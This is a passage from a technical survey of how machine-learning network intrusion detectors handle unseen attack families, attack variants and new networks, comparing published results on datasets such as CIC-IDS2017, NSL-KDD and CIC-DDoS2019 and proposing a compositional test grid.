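XGBoost detects from 11% to 70% of unseen attacks, depending on how the results are averaged. If the average excludes DoS and DDoS, XGBoost does about as badly as the neural networks, and only the random forest does noticeably better. Removing both flooding families from training together would be a stricter test, but Zaro did not try this.

Results for the small families are very noisy. Web attacks have 32 test flows per seed, so each flow changes the detection rate by about three percentage points, and Zaro draws no conclusions from this family or from botnet. Zaro excludes infiltration, with 36 flows, and Heartbleed, with 11. Even a large family may come from very few attacks. Campos counts only one DDoS campaign and one botnet campaign in this dataset.

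An attack can be noticed even when a detector flags few of its flows. XGBoost detected 10% of port-scan flows, which produced about 220 alarms in a test set where benign traffic caused around 400. An analyst who grouped the alarms by source might well notice the scan. The 1D-CNN detected 0% of password-guessing flows, so there were no alarms for that attack to group.

### What "unseen" means for a pretrained model

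Removing an attack family from the training data guarantees that the family is new to a detector trained from scratch. But language models are pretrained on huge collections of text that may include descriptions and examples of the same attacks.

Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, studied this problem using web requests, which a language model can read as text. They removed each of seven attack families, one at a time, from training and from the data used to set thresholds. Each model could send 5% of benign requests to a slower second stage for closer inspection, and they measured how many attacks it sent there.

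Path traversal attacks try to reach files outside a website's own folders. ModernBERT, a small pretrained language model trained further on labelled requests, sent 99.8% of these attacks to the second stage when its training data included the family and 55.4% when it did not. The test requests were the same in both cases, so the missing family must have caused the drop. Over ten training runs without the family, the rate varied between 50% and 81%. The rate for a simpler model that counts short character sequences fell from 97.3% to 2.1% without the family.

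Jev and Clef, two commercial models that answer a question about a text with a probability, sent at least 97.6% of every attack family to the second stage without any training on the researchers' data. Their thresholds depend only on benign traffic, so leaving out a family does not change their decisions. The attack examples come from public lists, and neither provider fully documents its training data, so the models may have seen these examples in pretraining. The models work without local examples of an attack, which is useful to an operator, but the result does not show how they would handle an attack absent from their pretraining.

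Testing detectors on vulnerabilities published after their release partly solves this problem. Jev caught all nine exploits of vulnerabilities published after its release, and Clef caught four of five published after its own. Nine out of nine is still compatible with a true detection rate as low as 66%, and all nine exploits belong to known types of attack. Some of the success may also come from the form of the requests. When the researchers replaced the attack in 62 exploit requests with a harmless value, Jev still sent 37% of them to the second stage, although its limit for ordinary traffic was 5%.

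An older model would allow a cleaner test. Kisielewicz and colleagues tried T0, a language model trained before Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library, was disclosed in December 2021. They could not use it because it ranked ordinary web attacks below benign requests. They had more success with a set of handwritten detection rules released in June 2021. A general rule about shell expressions blocked every Log4Shell attack placed in a request's parameters, though the full rule set also blocked 2.4% of benign requests. The rule set blocked 2% of the same attacks when they were placed in the request's headers, which the shell-expression rule does not check.

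## New variants of attacks the detector already knows

Removing a whole attack family from training is a harsh test if, as some intrusion experts believe, most new attacks are variants of known ones. Researchers test detection of variants in three ways:

- They use a dataset whose test part already contains attack types that are absent from the training part.
- They withhold one labelled sub-class, such as Slowloris, and keep the rest of its family in training.
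- They run attacks again with other tools or settings and give the detector the new traffic.

Existing datasets are easy to use, but they cover only attacks that someone has already recorded. With new traffic, researchers can isolate the effect of a single setting, although the traffic usually also comes from a different network.

### Attack types found only in NSL-KDD's test set

The NSL-KDD test set contains 14 attack types, inherited from KDD'99, that are absent from the training set. *Jev-IDS* (Severo, Quincozes and Dias, 2026) tests the commercial model Jev on 2,000 flows from this test set, 874 benign and 1,126 malicious. Of the malicious flows, 300 belong to the unseen types.

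Jev received each flow as a line of text, with a description of five categories: normal traffic, denial of service, probing, remote-to-local attacks and user-to-root attacks. In some runs it also received labelled examples from each category. One random forest was trained on the same examples and another on the full training set. Every detector raised an alarm at an attack probability of 0.5 or more, except the Isolation Forest, which used its own anomaly score. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

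| Detector | Examples per category | Known types, % detected | Novel types, % detected | False-positive rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0 | 66.5 | 62.2 | 2.4 |
| Jev | 1 | 79.0 | 74.7 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 6.6 |
| Random forest | 1 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Random forest | 8 | 96.4 | 91.2 | 32 |
| Random forest | Full training set | 76.4 | 26.3 | 2.4 |
| Isolation Forest | Benign flows only | 64.3 | 57.3 | 2.1 |

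The random forest with one example per category caught every novel attack because it flagged almost everything. It trained on one benign flow and four attack flows. In a standard random forest, each tree trains on a sample drawn with replacement, so about a third of the trees ((4/5)⁵ ≈ 0.33) would have had no benign flow and would always predict "attack". A benign flow then avoids an alarm only if about three quarters of the remaining trees classify it as benign.

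Jev without examples, the Isolation Forest and the fully trained random forest had almost the same false-positive rate, so they are easier to compare. The random forest caught the most known attacks and by far the fewest novel ones. Its AUROC was still 0.964, so a lower threshold would have caught more novel attacks. It also missed 24% of the known types, so the test set must differ from the training set in more than attack names.

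Jev does worse than its average on remote-to-local attacks, in which an outsider gains access to a machine, for instance by guessing a password. With labelled examples, Jev caught only 15% to 26% of the novel attacks in this category, and Gemini caught at most 7%. Such attacks can look like ordinary logins in a summary record. The reported percentages are all consistent with a group of just 42 flows, each tested with three different draws of examples. If the group did have 42 flows, they account for all of Jev's lead over Gemini on novel attacks when the models had four or eight examples per category.

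Severo and colleagues present NSL-KDD as a benchmark for controlled comparison, not as a stand-in for current networks. Its traffic dates from 1998, before streaming video and before most websites used encryption, so a false-positive rate measured on its benign flows is a poor guide to the rate on a modern network. An attack also counts as novel if its name is missing from the training set, even if it behaves much like a known one. NSL-KDD has been public since 2009, so its records may also have been in the pretraining data for Jev and Gemini.

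### Withholding one tool and keeping its siblings

The detector in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection System* (Tellache, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2024) has one small neural network for each attack group and another that combines the outputs into a final label. The team withheld two sub-classes of CIC-IDS2017, Slowloris from the denial-of-service group and cross-site scripting (which plants hostile code in a web page) from the web attacks.

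| Withheld sub-class | Siblings left in training | Test flows | Detection rate | After retraining with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowloris | Hulk, DDoS, GoldenEye, SlowHTTPTest | 1,159 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Cross-site scripting | Web password guessing, SQL injection | 130 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

They attribute the high detection rate for cross-site scripting to its close resemblance to the other web attacks. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they trained the detector on all the sub-classes and had it tell them apart, it usually mistook the web attacks it misclassified for other web attacks.

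The training data also included SlowHTTPTest, an attack similar to Slowloris, but it made up only about 1.5% of the group's training flows, and nearly all the others came from fast floods. Training on one similar attack may therefore not be enough if the rest of the group looks different. The detection rate for the whole denial-of-service group was still 0.99 because Slowloris was a small part of it, so a researcher who reported only group scores would have missed the failure.

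In a more recent test, from November 2026, Campos held out one attack run at a time from CIC-IDS2017. Each of the five denial-of-service runs used a different tool, so holding out a run also held out its tool. The best binary detector had an F1 of 0.596, compared with 0.997 for a random forest on a random split. On the corrected version of the dataset, the best F1 was 0.949 and the detection rate was 91%. Much of the apparent failure on the original data therefore came from faulty flows and labels. These scores pool all attacks, including the botnet and others with only one run, so they do not measure how well the detector handled any particular tool.

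Shallow trees worked better than deep ones on the corrected data. XGBoost's detection rate fell from 91% with trees of depth 3 to 77% with trees of depth 10, while precision stayed at about 0.99. Deeper trees can fit finer details of the tools in the training data, which a new tool may not share.

### Why transfer can work in only one direction

Suppose benign flows send at most 50 packets per second, one flooding tool sends 1,000 and another sends 200. A decision tree usually sets its threshold halfway between the nearest benign and attack values. A tree trained on the faster tool therefore sets its threshold at 525 and misses the slower one, while a tree trained on the slower tool sets it at 125 and detects both. Neither tree detects Slowloris, which sends fewer packets per second than most benign traffic.

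Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Novel Application Layer Cybervariants using Supervised Learning*, found this kind of asymmetry in experiments. They trained classifiers on benign traffic and one attack, then tested them on another attack of the same broad type. Their 103 features describe individual web requests and the connections that carry them. In the 2017 data, a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent, detected web password guessing with an F1 of 0.967 after training on cross-site scripting, but only 0.571 after training on password guessing itself. When it was trained on password guessing and tested on cross-site scripting, its F1 was at most 0.140.

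Cross-site scripting was hard to detect here, although Tellache and colleagues caught 91% of it. The two scores are not directly comparable because F1 also counts false alarms. But whether one attack resembles another depends on the features and the model as well as the attacks.

The researchers also tried every combination of the remaining attacks as training data. The next table gives results for the 2018 data. "Best without" is the highest F1 from any combination that excludes the tested attack.

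| Tested attack | Random forest, trained on it | Random forest, best without | Naive Bayes, trained on it | Naive Bayes, best without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hulk | 1.000 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| GoldenEye | 0.991 | 0.100 | 0.992 | 0.862 |
| HOIC | 0.996 | 0.000 | 0.996 | 0.853 |
| LOIC | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.288 |
| Slowloris | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.988 | 0.922 |

Naive Bayes and the random forest perform almost equally well on the attacks they were trained on, but naive Bayes does far better on most of the others. Testing only on known attacks would not have revealed this difference. Van de Bijl and colleagues attribute the random forest's failures to the large excess of benign traffic in the training data, which they could have reduced by dropping some benign examples.

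The "best without" scores are optimistic, because choosing the best combination requires knowing the results on the new attack. Even so, some attacks remained hard to detect. On the 2017 data, no combination gave an F1 above 0.40 for SlowHTTPTest, even though Slowloris was available for training. In the reverse case, a training set that included SlowHTTPTest gave a much higher F1 of 0.878 for Slowloris.

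Adding more attacks to the training data did not always help. In the 2017 data, training on Hulk alone gave the best result for GoldenEye. The uneven transfer between denial-of-service tools suggests that they differ in important ways, although Campos merged them into one class, arguing that their variants "collapse into similar flow-level statistics".

### Running the attacks again

When a sub-class is withheld from training, the test attacks come from a different tool but still from the same test network. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2021), in *A Critique on the Use of Machine Learning on Public Datasets*, trained a detector on CIC-IDS2017 and tested it on denial-of-service attacks they ran in their own controlled network. In *Transferability of machine learning models learned from public intrusion detection datasets* (2022), they tested several detectors on the same mixture of attacks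 plus additional variants. In both papers, they concluded that near-perfect scores on a public dataset may not carry over to new traffic.

Van de Bijl and colleagues made a similar comparison with existing data by training on the 2017 attacks and testing on the 2018 ones. Although many of the attacks have the same names, the classifiers detected almost none of the denial-of-service attacks except Slowloris, which every model but naive Bayes detected well. These tests changed both the network and the attack runs, so they cannot show how much each contributed to the loss.

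Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) make a cleaner comparison in *KnowML*. They ran one flooding tool with five different settings, for 20 minutes each, from the same computer against the same web server. They then tested anomaly detectors trained only on benign traffic. The table shows F1 for one of these detectors, the group of small autoencoders from Kitsune, an earlier intrusion detection system. They trained it separately on four sets of features: one based on NetFlow, one from CICFlowMeter, Kitsune's own, and a new set called KnowML.

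| Effect of the setting on traffic | NetFlow-based | CICFlowMeter | Kitsune | KnowML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady requests on an open connection | 0.030 | 0.162 | 1.000 | 0.974 |
| Requests with large bodies | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.930 |
| Large requests with timed delays | 0.000 | 0.161 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| Requests whose replies the attacker reads | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.843 |
| Requests with long gaps between them | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.864 |

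With Kitsune's features, changing one setting dropped F1 from almost 1 to 0. The computers, network and tool were the same, so only the traffic pattern can explain the difference. Kitsune's features mostly describe packet volume and timing, and an attack with long gaps or a normal exchange of requests and replies may not stand out in either.

### Three ways in which features fail

The five runs belong to a larger test of 28 variants from three attack families: TCP denial of service, web-request denial of service, and SSH password guessing. Some variants come from CIC-IDS2017 and CICIoT2023. Guo and colleagues simulated four others by altering benign traffic from these datasets, and collaborators supplied two password-guessing runs that differ in one setting. An earlier manuscript of the study, *KNOWML*, identifies three reasons why detectors miss variants.

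A detector's features may leave out the property that an attack changes. The Nkiller2 attack manipulates the TCP window size, the field that specifies how much data a computer is ready to receive. It can leave packet sizes and the gaps between packets unchanged. With Kitsune's features, which do not include the window size, F1 was 0.999 on an ordinary TCP flood but 0 on Nkiller2. CICFlowMeter records window sizes, and with its features F1 was between 0.78 and 0.87.

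Many feature sets also concentrate on throughput, so they work well for floods but poorly for attacks that send little traffic or match the normal rate. For example, guessing passwords over a single long-lived connection does not raise the number of connections.

The remaining problem is that many detectors examine each flow separately. In a distributed flood, each source may send an ordinary amount of traffic, so the attack is obvious only from the total traffic reaching the victim. On one such flood, the autoencoders had an F1 of 0 with the NetFlow-based and CICFlowMeter features, and 0.995 with Kitsune's features, which combine traffic from several connections.

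The current version of the study lists only two gaps, missing features and failure to combine traffic, but still sorts most of its variants into three groups.

### Features derived from attack tools

KnowML's 214 features come from the public documentation of attack tools. Guo and colleagues collected 7,853 software repositories by searching for the names of the three attack families. A language model extracted each tool's options, and a program grouped options with similar meanings. People then chose a measurable traffic feature for each group. For options that tools offer together, they added combined features that count traffic from all sources to the same destination.

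The detectors were tuned to allow a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%. This limit greatly affects the results. One baseline detector caught 94% of Hulk flows when it could wrongly flag 10% of benign traffic, but only 10% of them at the 0.1% limit. The next table again gives F1 for the group of autoencoders.

| Variant | NetFlow-based | CICFlowMeter | Kitsune | KnowML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nkiller2 | 0.000 | 0.845 | 0.000 | 0.928 |
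| Web requests with an oversized header | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.980 |
| SSH password guessing on one connection | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.999 |
| Slowloris in CIC-IDS2017 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.982 |
| Distributed flood of connection-closing packets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Password guessing in CIC-IDS2017 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.224 |

KnowML's false-positive rates on held-out benign traffic were also low, ranging from 0% to 0.0137% across all three models and both public datasets, compared with 0.003% to 0.197% for the other feature sets. Its better detection therefore did not come from raising more alarms on this traffic.

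More elaborate learning methods did not make up for missing features. Guo and colleagues gave Kitsune's features to AOC-IDS and Trident, two methods designed to adapt to new attacks, and tested them on six attack variants that simpler models had missed. Both still scored 0 on Nkiller2 and two others. Trident did well on the remaining three but flagged 20.7% of benign traffic.

They conclude that the features matter more than the model, which is true for Nkiller2 but less so for some other variants. With Kitsune's features, F1 on the run of steady web requests was 0.006 for a Gaussian mixture model, which describes normal traffic as a blend of bell curves, and 0.996 for a single autoencoder. With KnowML's features, F1 on password guessing in CIC-IDS2017 was 0.96 for the mixture model but 0.45 and 0.22 for the two kinds of autoencoder.

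### Whether the designers already knew the test variants

The detectors were trained without any attacks, so all 28 variants were new to them, but the people who designed the features probably knew of some. The tools behind many of the test attacks are public, and Guo and colleagues do not report removing them from the collection before designing KnowML. Several features, including TCP window sizes, malformed web headers and a count of fragmented acknowledgement packets, closely match attacks in the tests.

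Nkiller2 is the clearest case, since the paper uses the window size to explain how a tool's option becomes a feature. The result shows that a detector that measures window sizes can notice abnormal ones, but not that the method would have provided the right feature for an attack its designers had not considered. Guo and colleagues accept this limit and exclude entirely new strategies that have no public implementation.

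The two SSH password-guessing runs are somewhat better evidence of generalisation. KnowML records which options a tool has but ignores their values. F1 was above 0.999 whether the tool opened a new connection for each guess or reused one. This suggests the features cover more than one configuration, although both runs used the same tool.

A stronger test would use features built only from repositories published before a certain date and try them on variants that appeared later. Another would exclude every repository for one tool when designing the features, then test them on that tool's traffic. The people who choose the final features by hand would also have to do so without knowing the test attacks.

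The captured attacks come from different networks than the benign training traffic, so a detector could flag them partly because they come from an unfamiliar computer. For example, KnowML includes features for the time-to-live, a counter that decreases at each router a packet passes. Its value depends on the sender's operating system and the route, as well as on any attack. The reported false-positive rates cover benign traffic from the two public datasets, so they cannot rule this problem out. The attacks simulated from the datasets' own traffic are less affected by it but more artificial.

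The password-guessing results give mixed evidence of such an effect. KnowML scored above 0.999 with all three models on the runs from the outside collaborators. On two datasets that each take attacks and benign traffic from the same network, it scored between 0.22 and 0.96 (CIC-IDS2017) and about 0.97 (CICIoT2023). Researchers could settle the question by recording benign traffic on the computers used for the new attacks and reporting how much of it the detector flags.

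## Unseen combinations of attack and network

A detector can also face a known attack on a known network where that attack has never occurred before. Suppose a company monitors three sites and has recorded port scans at only two of them. It would like to know whether its detector will catch the first scan at the third site. A compositional test measures this, and it has two conditions:

- Every single value in the test, such as the attack, network, service or period, occurs somewhere in the training data.
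- The tested combination of values does not.

In a compositional test, the training data includes the attack and the network separately, and only their combination is new. A leave-one-family-out test differs because the attack is missing from training. A cross-dataset test, which trains on one dataset and tests on another, differs because the network is new. The attack tools, feature extraction and labelling usually change along with the network, so any of these could cause a low score. The settings of a single attack can also be combined in new ways, which is why Guo and colleagues added features for options that attack tools offer together.

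### A grid of three attacks and three networks

No published intrusion benchmark seems to withhold combinations of attack and network in this way, so the following grid is a proposed test. A researcher runs the same three attacks on each of three networks, using the same tools and settings, and records benign traffic on each network.

| | Office | University | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowloris | Test | Train | Train |
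| Port scan | Train | Test | Train |
| Password guessing | Train | Train | Test |

Every attack and every network appears twice in training. In the next round, the researcher moves each test cell one column to the right, with the last column wrapping around to the first. After three rounds, each of the nine cells has been tested once.

The detection rate in a test cell is hard to interpret without comparing it to that of a ceiling model, which is trained on all nine cells. Suppose the ceiling model catches 95% of the password guessing at the hospital and the six-cell model catches 60%. Leaving that combination out of training then lowers the detection rate by 35 percentage points. If the ceiling model catches only 62%, the attack is hard to detect at the hospital. A model trained without password guessing examples from any network gives a lower reference point. If it also catches 60%, the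 examples from the office and the university did not help.

The two main models need equal amounts of training data. If the first trains on 1,200 attack flows from each of six cells, or 7,200 in total, the ceiling model should train on 800 from each of nine cells. Its examples from the tested cells should come from different attack runs than the test flows, because near-copies would inflate its score.

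All the recordings must also go through the same feature extractor. *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti, 2022) gives the example of one dataset that records durations in milliseconds and another that uses seconds. The same attack would then appear to last a thousand times longer in the first dataset.

### Learning the network instead of the attack

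The remaining control is to include benign traffic from every network in both training and test. Flow features partly reflect the network. For example, gaps between packets are longer where the round trip is slow. If the researcher leaves the office's benign traffic out of training, every office flow the detector trains on is an attack, and it can learn to label all office traffic as attacks. It will then catch every Slowloris flow at the office, which looks like perfect generalisation, but it will also flag every benign office flow. The researcher will only notice these false alarms if the test includes benign office traffic.

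A detector can fail even when trained on benign traffic from all three networks. Suppose benign flows last 5 to 60 seconds, scans and password guesses are shorter, and Slowloris flows are longer. One rule flags any flow shorter than 5 or longer than 60 seconds. Another does the same at the university and the hospital but flags only the short flows at the office, where no Slowloris occurred in training. Both rules classify all the training data correctly, but only the first catches Slowloris at the office.

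Apruzzese and colleagues describe a test that comes close to a compositional one. They arrange datasets in a matrix, with a row for each network and a column for each attack, and derive ten types of test from it. In one type, the detector is trained on benign traffic from the operator's network and an attack from another network, then tested on the same attack in the operator's network. This meets both conditions for a compositional test, but the network alone distinguishes benign traffic from attacks in the training data. A detector that learned to label all traffic from the operator's network as benign would miss every attack in the test.

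They did not run this type of test, and because their datasets share no attack types, they could not have done so without merging classes. They also ran a test in which the benign flows came from one network and the attacks, in both the training and test data, came from others. They report a dramatic improvement over detectors that had not trained on those attacks. Some of that improvement could come from the detectors recognising the foreign network, although removing exact addresses and ports reduced this risk. They warn that such results need further checks.

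*Network Flow Integration to Improve Generalization of Machine Learning-Based IDS* (Santos and Miani, 2026) reports a more direct sign of the shortcut. Santos and Miani extracted all the flows with the same program, then trained XGBoost on one of three datasets and tested it on another. They then replaced part of the training data with benign flows from the test network. The table shows the results of using 40% of that network's benign flows.

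| Training → test | Detection rate before, % | Detection rate after, % | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 → CIC-IDS2017 | 8.6 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| UNSW-NB15 → CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| CIC-IDS2017 → UNSW-NB15 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| CIC-IDS2017 → CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 50.3 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 → UNSW-NB15 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 → CIC-IDS2017 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

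The detection rate and the false-positive rate were both 0.00% in every pairing, whether Santos and Miani added 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the benign flows. The detector labelled practically everything from the new network benign, as it would if it had learned to treat all traffic from that network as benign. Santos and Miani suggest instead that the added flows made the two classes harder to separate. That explanation fits poorly with the AUROC, which rose in three of the six pairings above. In those three, the detector could have caught many attacks with a lower threshold.

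The result matters in practice because benign traffic is the easiest kind for an operator to collect. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend always training on benign traffic from the network where the detector will run, since networks vary so much. This is sensible for keeping false alarms down, but if all the attack examples come from other networks, the detector can learn this shortcut.

### Transfer between two similar datasets

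Researchers most often test transfer between CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The two datasets share a feature extractor, a system for simulating users and many attack tools, but the 2017 network had 14 machines and the 2018 network had 500 in Amazon's cloud. The pair comes about as close as existing public data does to changing only the network.

*Towards Model Generalization for Intrusion Detection* (Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of four anomaly detectors trained on benign traffic. When the detectors were moved from one dataset to the other, their accuracy fell by an average of 25.63% in relative terms and their AUROC by 30.45%, from a mean of 0.93 to 0.65. About 73% of the test flows were attacks, so flagging every flow would have given an accuracy of about 0.73. Only three of the eight transferred detectors did better.

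Some of the loss came from thresholds that did not suit the new network. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal traffic, had the best AUROC after transfer, at 0.77, but its precision and recall imply that it flagged over 99% of benign flows. An Isolation Forest caught only 36% of attacks, though Verkerken and colleagues note that a lower threshold would have improved its score. They also blame the change in attacks. Port scans, which were easy to detect in the 2017 data, do not occur in the 2018 data. Infiltration grew from 36 flows to about 130,000 and became harder to detect.

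Supervised detectors transfer badly too. *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Cantone, Marrocco and Bria, 2024) tested four classifiers on both original datasets and their corrected versions. The average Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.946 within a dataset and 0.294 across datasets. The cross-dataset average counts one score, printed as −0.153, as positive. If the minus sign is right, the average is 0.274.

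Detectors did not transfer better on the corrected data. With the minus sign, the average MCC from 2017 to 2018 was 0.31 on the original data and 0.03 on the corrected data. From 2018 to 2017, it was 0.40 on the original data and 0.35 on the corrected data. The corrected versions also leave out infiltration and have slightly different features, so the corrections may not be the only cause of the difference. Results also depended heavily on the model. On the corrected data, a simple linear classifier trained on 2018 scored 0.60 on 2017, while a decision tree scored 0.01, although the tree had done better than the linear classifier on the 2018 data.

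Cantone and colleagues also trained on one attack at a time and found that transfer sometimes works in only one direction. Models trained on FTP password guessing from 2017 detected it very well in 2018, but models trained on the 2018 version had an MCC below 0.01 on the 2017 one. Cantone and colleagues suggest that the samples in one dataset may represent only a narrow part of the attack. The flow counts support this. The 2018 data has 193,354 flows of this attack, but only 54 remained after *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* removed duplicates and faulty records, so a model trained on the 2018 data sees very few distinct examples. The good result on the 2018 data is also weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because the test may consist of the same few dozen flows repeated thousands of times.

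In *Characterizing the Impact of Data-Damaged Models on Generalization Strength in Intrusion Detection*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2023) trained 12 kinds of model on 2017 attacks and tested them on 2018 attacks. They list the tools behind each attack alongside the scores. The table gives a separate score for each group when the 2018 attacks of one kind fall into two groups.

| Attack | Tools in 2018 compared with 2017 | Best F1 on 2018 |
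|---|---|---|
| FTP and SSH password guessing | Same | 1.00 |
| Denial of service with web requests | Same | 0.85 |
| DDoS with LOIC web requests | Same | 0.97 |
| DDoS with LOIC over UDP, and HOIC | New | 1.00 |
| Botnet | One kept, one added | 0.98 |
| Web attacks | Undocumented | 0.43 and 0.38 |
| Infiltration | Partly changed | 0.18 and 0.43 |

Attacks whose tools stayed the same transferred well, which suggests that a change of network alone does not necessarily defeat a detector. The UDP and HOIC floods also transferred, despite the new tools. The low scores for web attacks and infiltration could also be because the 2017 data contains few examples of either.

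These scores are optimistic because they are the best from many combinations of algorithm, scaling and training size. For LOIC web requests, with training on 2017 data and testing on 2018 data, the best F1 in the table is 0.97, but Cantone and colleagues' four classifiers had an MCC near zero. A random forest trained on 2017 data and tested on 2018 data had an F1 of 0.776 in the experiments by Campos and 0.258 in those by Cantone and colleagues. A cross-dataset score depends heavily on how the researchers prepared the data and tuned the model.

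### From CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to CIC-DDoS2019

*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* describes a test with a larger change. The researcher trained a random forest on the benign and DDoS flows of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and tested it on each of the two days of CIC-DDoS2019. Although both datasets come from the same institute and were made with the same feature extractor, only 24 feature columns had matching names. Pairing columns with different names but the same meaning raised the number to 45. Of these 45 features, 36 had drifted severely by the population stability index.

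The MCC was −0.043 on the day with twelve attack types and −0.078 on the day with seven. A negative MCC means the forest flagged a smaller share of attack flows than of benign flows. Since it flagged only 0.6% and 0.8% of benign flows on those days, it missed more than 99% of attack flows on both.

The researcher then tried to repair the detector with labelled flows from the new network, taking the earliest 1%, 5% or 10% of each day and testing on the rest. The repair used Platt scaling, which left the forest unchanged and used the labelled flows only to fit an S-shaped curve that converts the forest's scores into new probabilities.

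The table also reports calibration error and AUPRC. Calibration error is the average gap between the detector's confidence and its accuracy. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures how well the detector ranks flows across all thresholds. The table gives the average AUPRC over the two classes, so random ranking would score about 0.5.

| Day | Labelled flows used | MCC | AUPRC | False-positive rate, % | Calibration error |
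|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve attack types | None | −0.043 | 0.551 | 0.6 | 0.928 |
| | 1% | 0.065 | 0.540 | 3.7 | 0.407 |
| | 5% | 0.262 | 0.540 | 14.7 | 0.140 |
| | 10% | 0.249 | 0.539 | 18.6 | 0.108 |
| Seven attack types | None | −0.078 | 0.874 | 0.8 | 0.906 |
| | 1% | 0.712 | 0.870 | 17.7 | 0.224 |
| | 5% | 0.694 | 0.870 | 26.8 | 0.039 |
| | 10% | 0.693 | 0.870 | 26.8 | 0.023 |

Recalibration corrected the detector's confidence on both days, but the detector could then usefully separate attacks from benign traffic on only one. On the day with seven attack types, the forest already ranked flows well, as measured by AUPRC, and only its threshold was wrong. On the other day the ranking was barely better than chance, and Platt scaling hardly changes the ranking. An operator who checked only the calibration error would have believed that recalibration had fixed the detector on both days.

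Even the better result, an MCC of about 0.7, is far from usable because it came with false alarms on 18% to 27% of benign flows. Although the sample was only 1% of each capture, it contained about 21,000 labelled flows on one day and 12,000 on the other. The paper recommends retraining as the default response to drift, but the researcher did not compare it with recalibration.

The test changes the attack as well as the network. The DDoS flows in training came from LOIC and HOIC, which flood the victim directly, whereas most attack types on the twelve-attack day flood it with replies from third-party servers. The researcher labelled all of these "DDoS", which makes a largely new attack look like a known one. The paper acknowledges that the failure combines feature drift with a change of task. The test cannot show how the forest would have handled LOIC on the new network.

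### Adding attack flows or descriptions

Santos and Miani also added denial-of-service flows from the test network to the training data. Detection of those attacks improved considerably, but detection of other attacks got worse, and the false-positive rate rose in some pairings. They took the added flows in their original order, so part of the improvement probably comes from recognising later flows of the same attack runs. They note that operators rarely have reliable labels for attacks on their own network.

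A written description of an attack is easier to obtain than labelled traffic. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *TriFusion-IDS*, built a detector that uses such descriptions:

1. One network encodes a flow's features, and another encodes its place in a graph that links flows with shared addresses.
2. A pretrained language model encodes a sentence describing each class, such as normal traffic or denial of service.
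3. Training moves each flow's code close to the code of the matching description.
4. At test time, the detector averages the codes of all the attack descriptions and raises an alarm if a flow is closer to this average than to the description of normal traffic.

They trained on one of three NetFlow datasets, tested on the other two, and compared their method with nine others. The table shows macro-F1 in the setting they label "100%".

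| Training → test | TriFusion-IDS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 → ToN-IoT | 0.58 | 0.52 (GraphCLIP) |
| UNSW-NB15 → CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.90 | 0.89 (GraphSAGE) |
| ToN-IoT → UNSW-NB15 | 0.60 | 0.63 (TabNet) |
| ToN-IoT → CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.88 | 0.77 (Anomal-E) |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 → UNSW-NB15 | 0.63 | 0.63 (GraphSAGE) |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 → ToN-IoT | 0.63 | 0.67 (TabNet) |

In this setting, TabNet, a neural network for tables, beat TriFusion-IDS in two pairings. Zhao and Zhong write that TriFusion-IDS, their method, beat all the others in every scenario, which is true in the setting they label 10% but not in this one. TriFusion-IDS is still the most consistent method, because its strongest competitor changes from one pairing to the next.

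The test dataset affects the scores more than the method does. Trained on UNSW-NB15, TriFusion-IDS scored 0.90 on one network and 0.58 on another. Here again, accuracy can be high even when detection is weak. In the 10% setting, TriFusion-IDS reached 96% accuracy when transferring from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to UNSW-NB15, but its macro-F1 of 0.65 implies an F1 of only about 0.31 for attacks. Zhao and Zhong do not report known and new attacks separately, so the scores do not show whether the detector can recognise a known attack on a different network.

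### What a failed transfer proves

Cross-dataset failure is common. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports another case, in which a random forest had an accuracy of 99.79% on ToN-IoT but did much worse when it was trained on one dataset and tested on another. Whatever the cause, such results are strong evidence that a high score on a public dataset does not justify installing the detector on another network.

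Poor detection of a familiar attack on a new network is weak evidence that the detector failed to learn what the attack looks like. The detector may rank flows well but use the wrong threshold, as on the seven-attack day of CIC-DDoS2019. The attack may be new despite its familiar name, or the measurements or labels for the same traffic may differ between the two datasets. Reporting AUROC or AUPRC on the new network shows whether the threshold is the problem. A ceiling model trained on both datasets helps with the other two explanations, because if it also fails on held-out flows, the features or labels are probably at fault.

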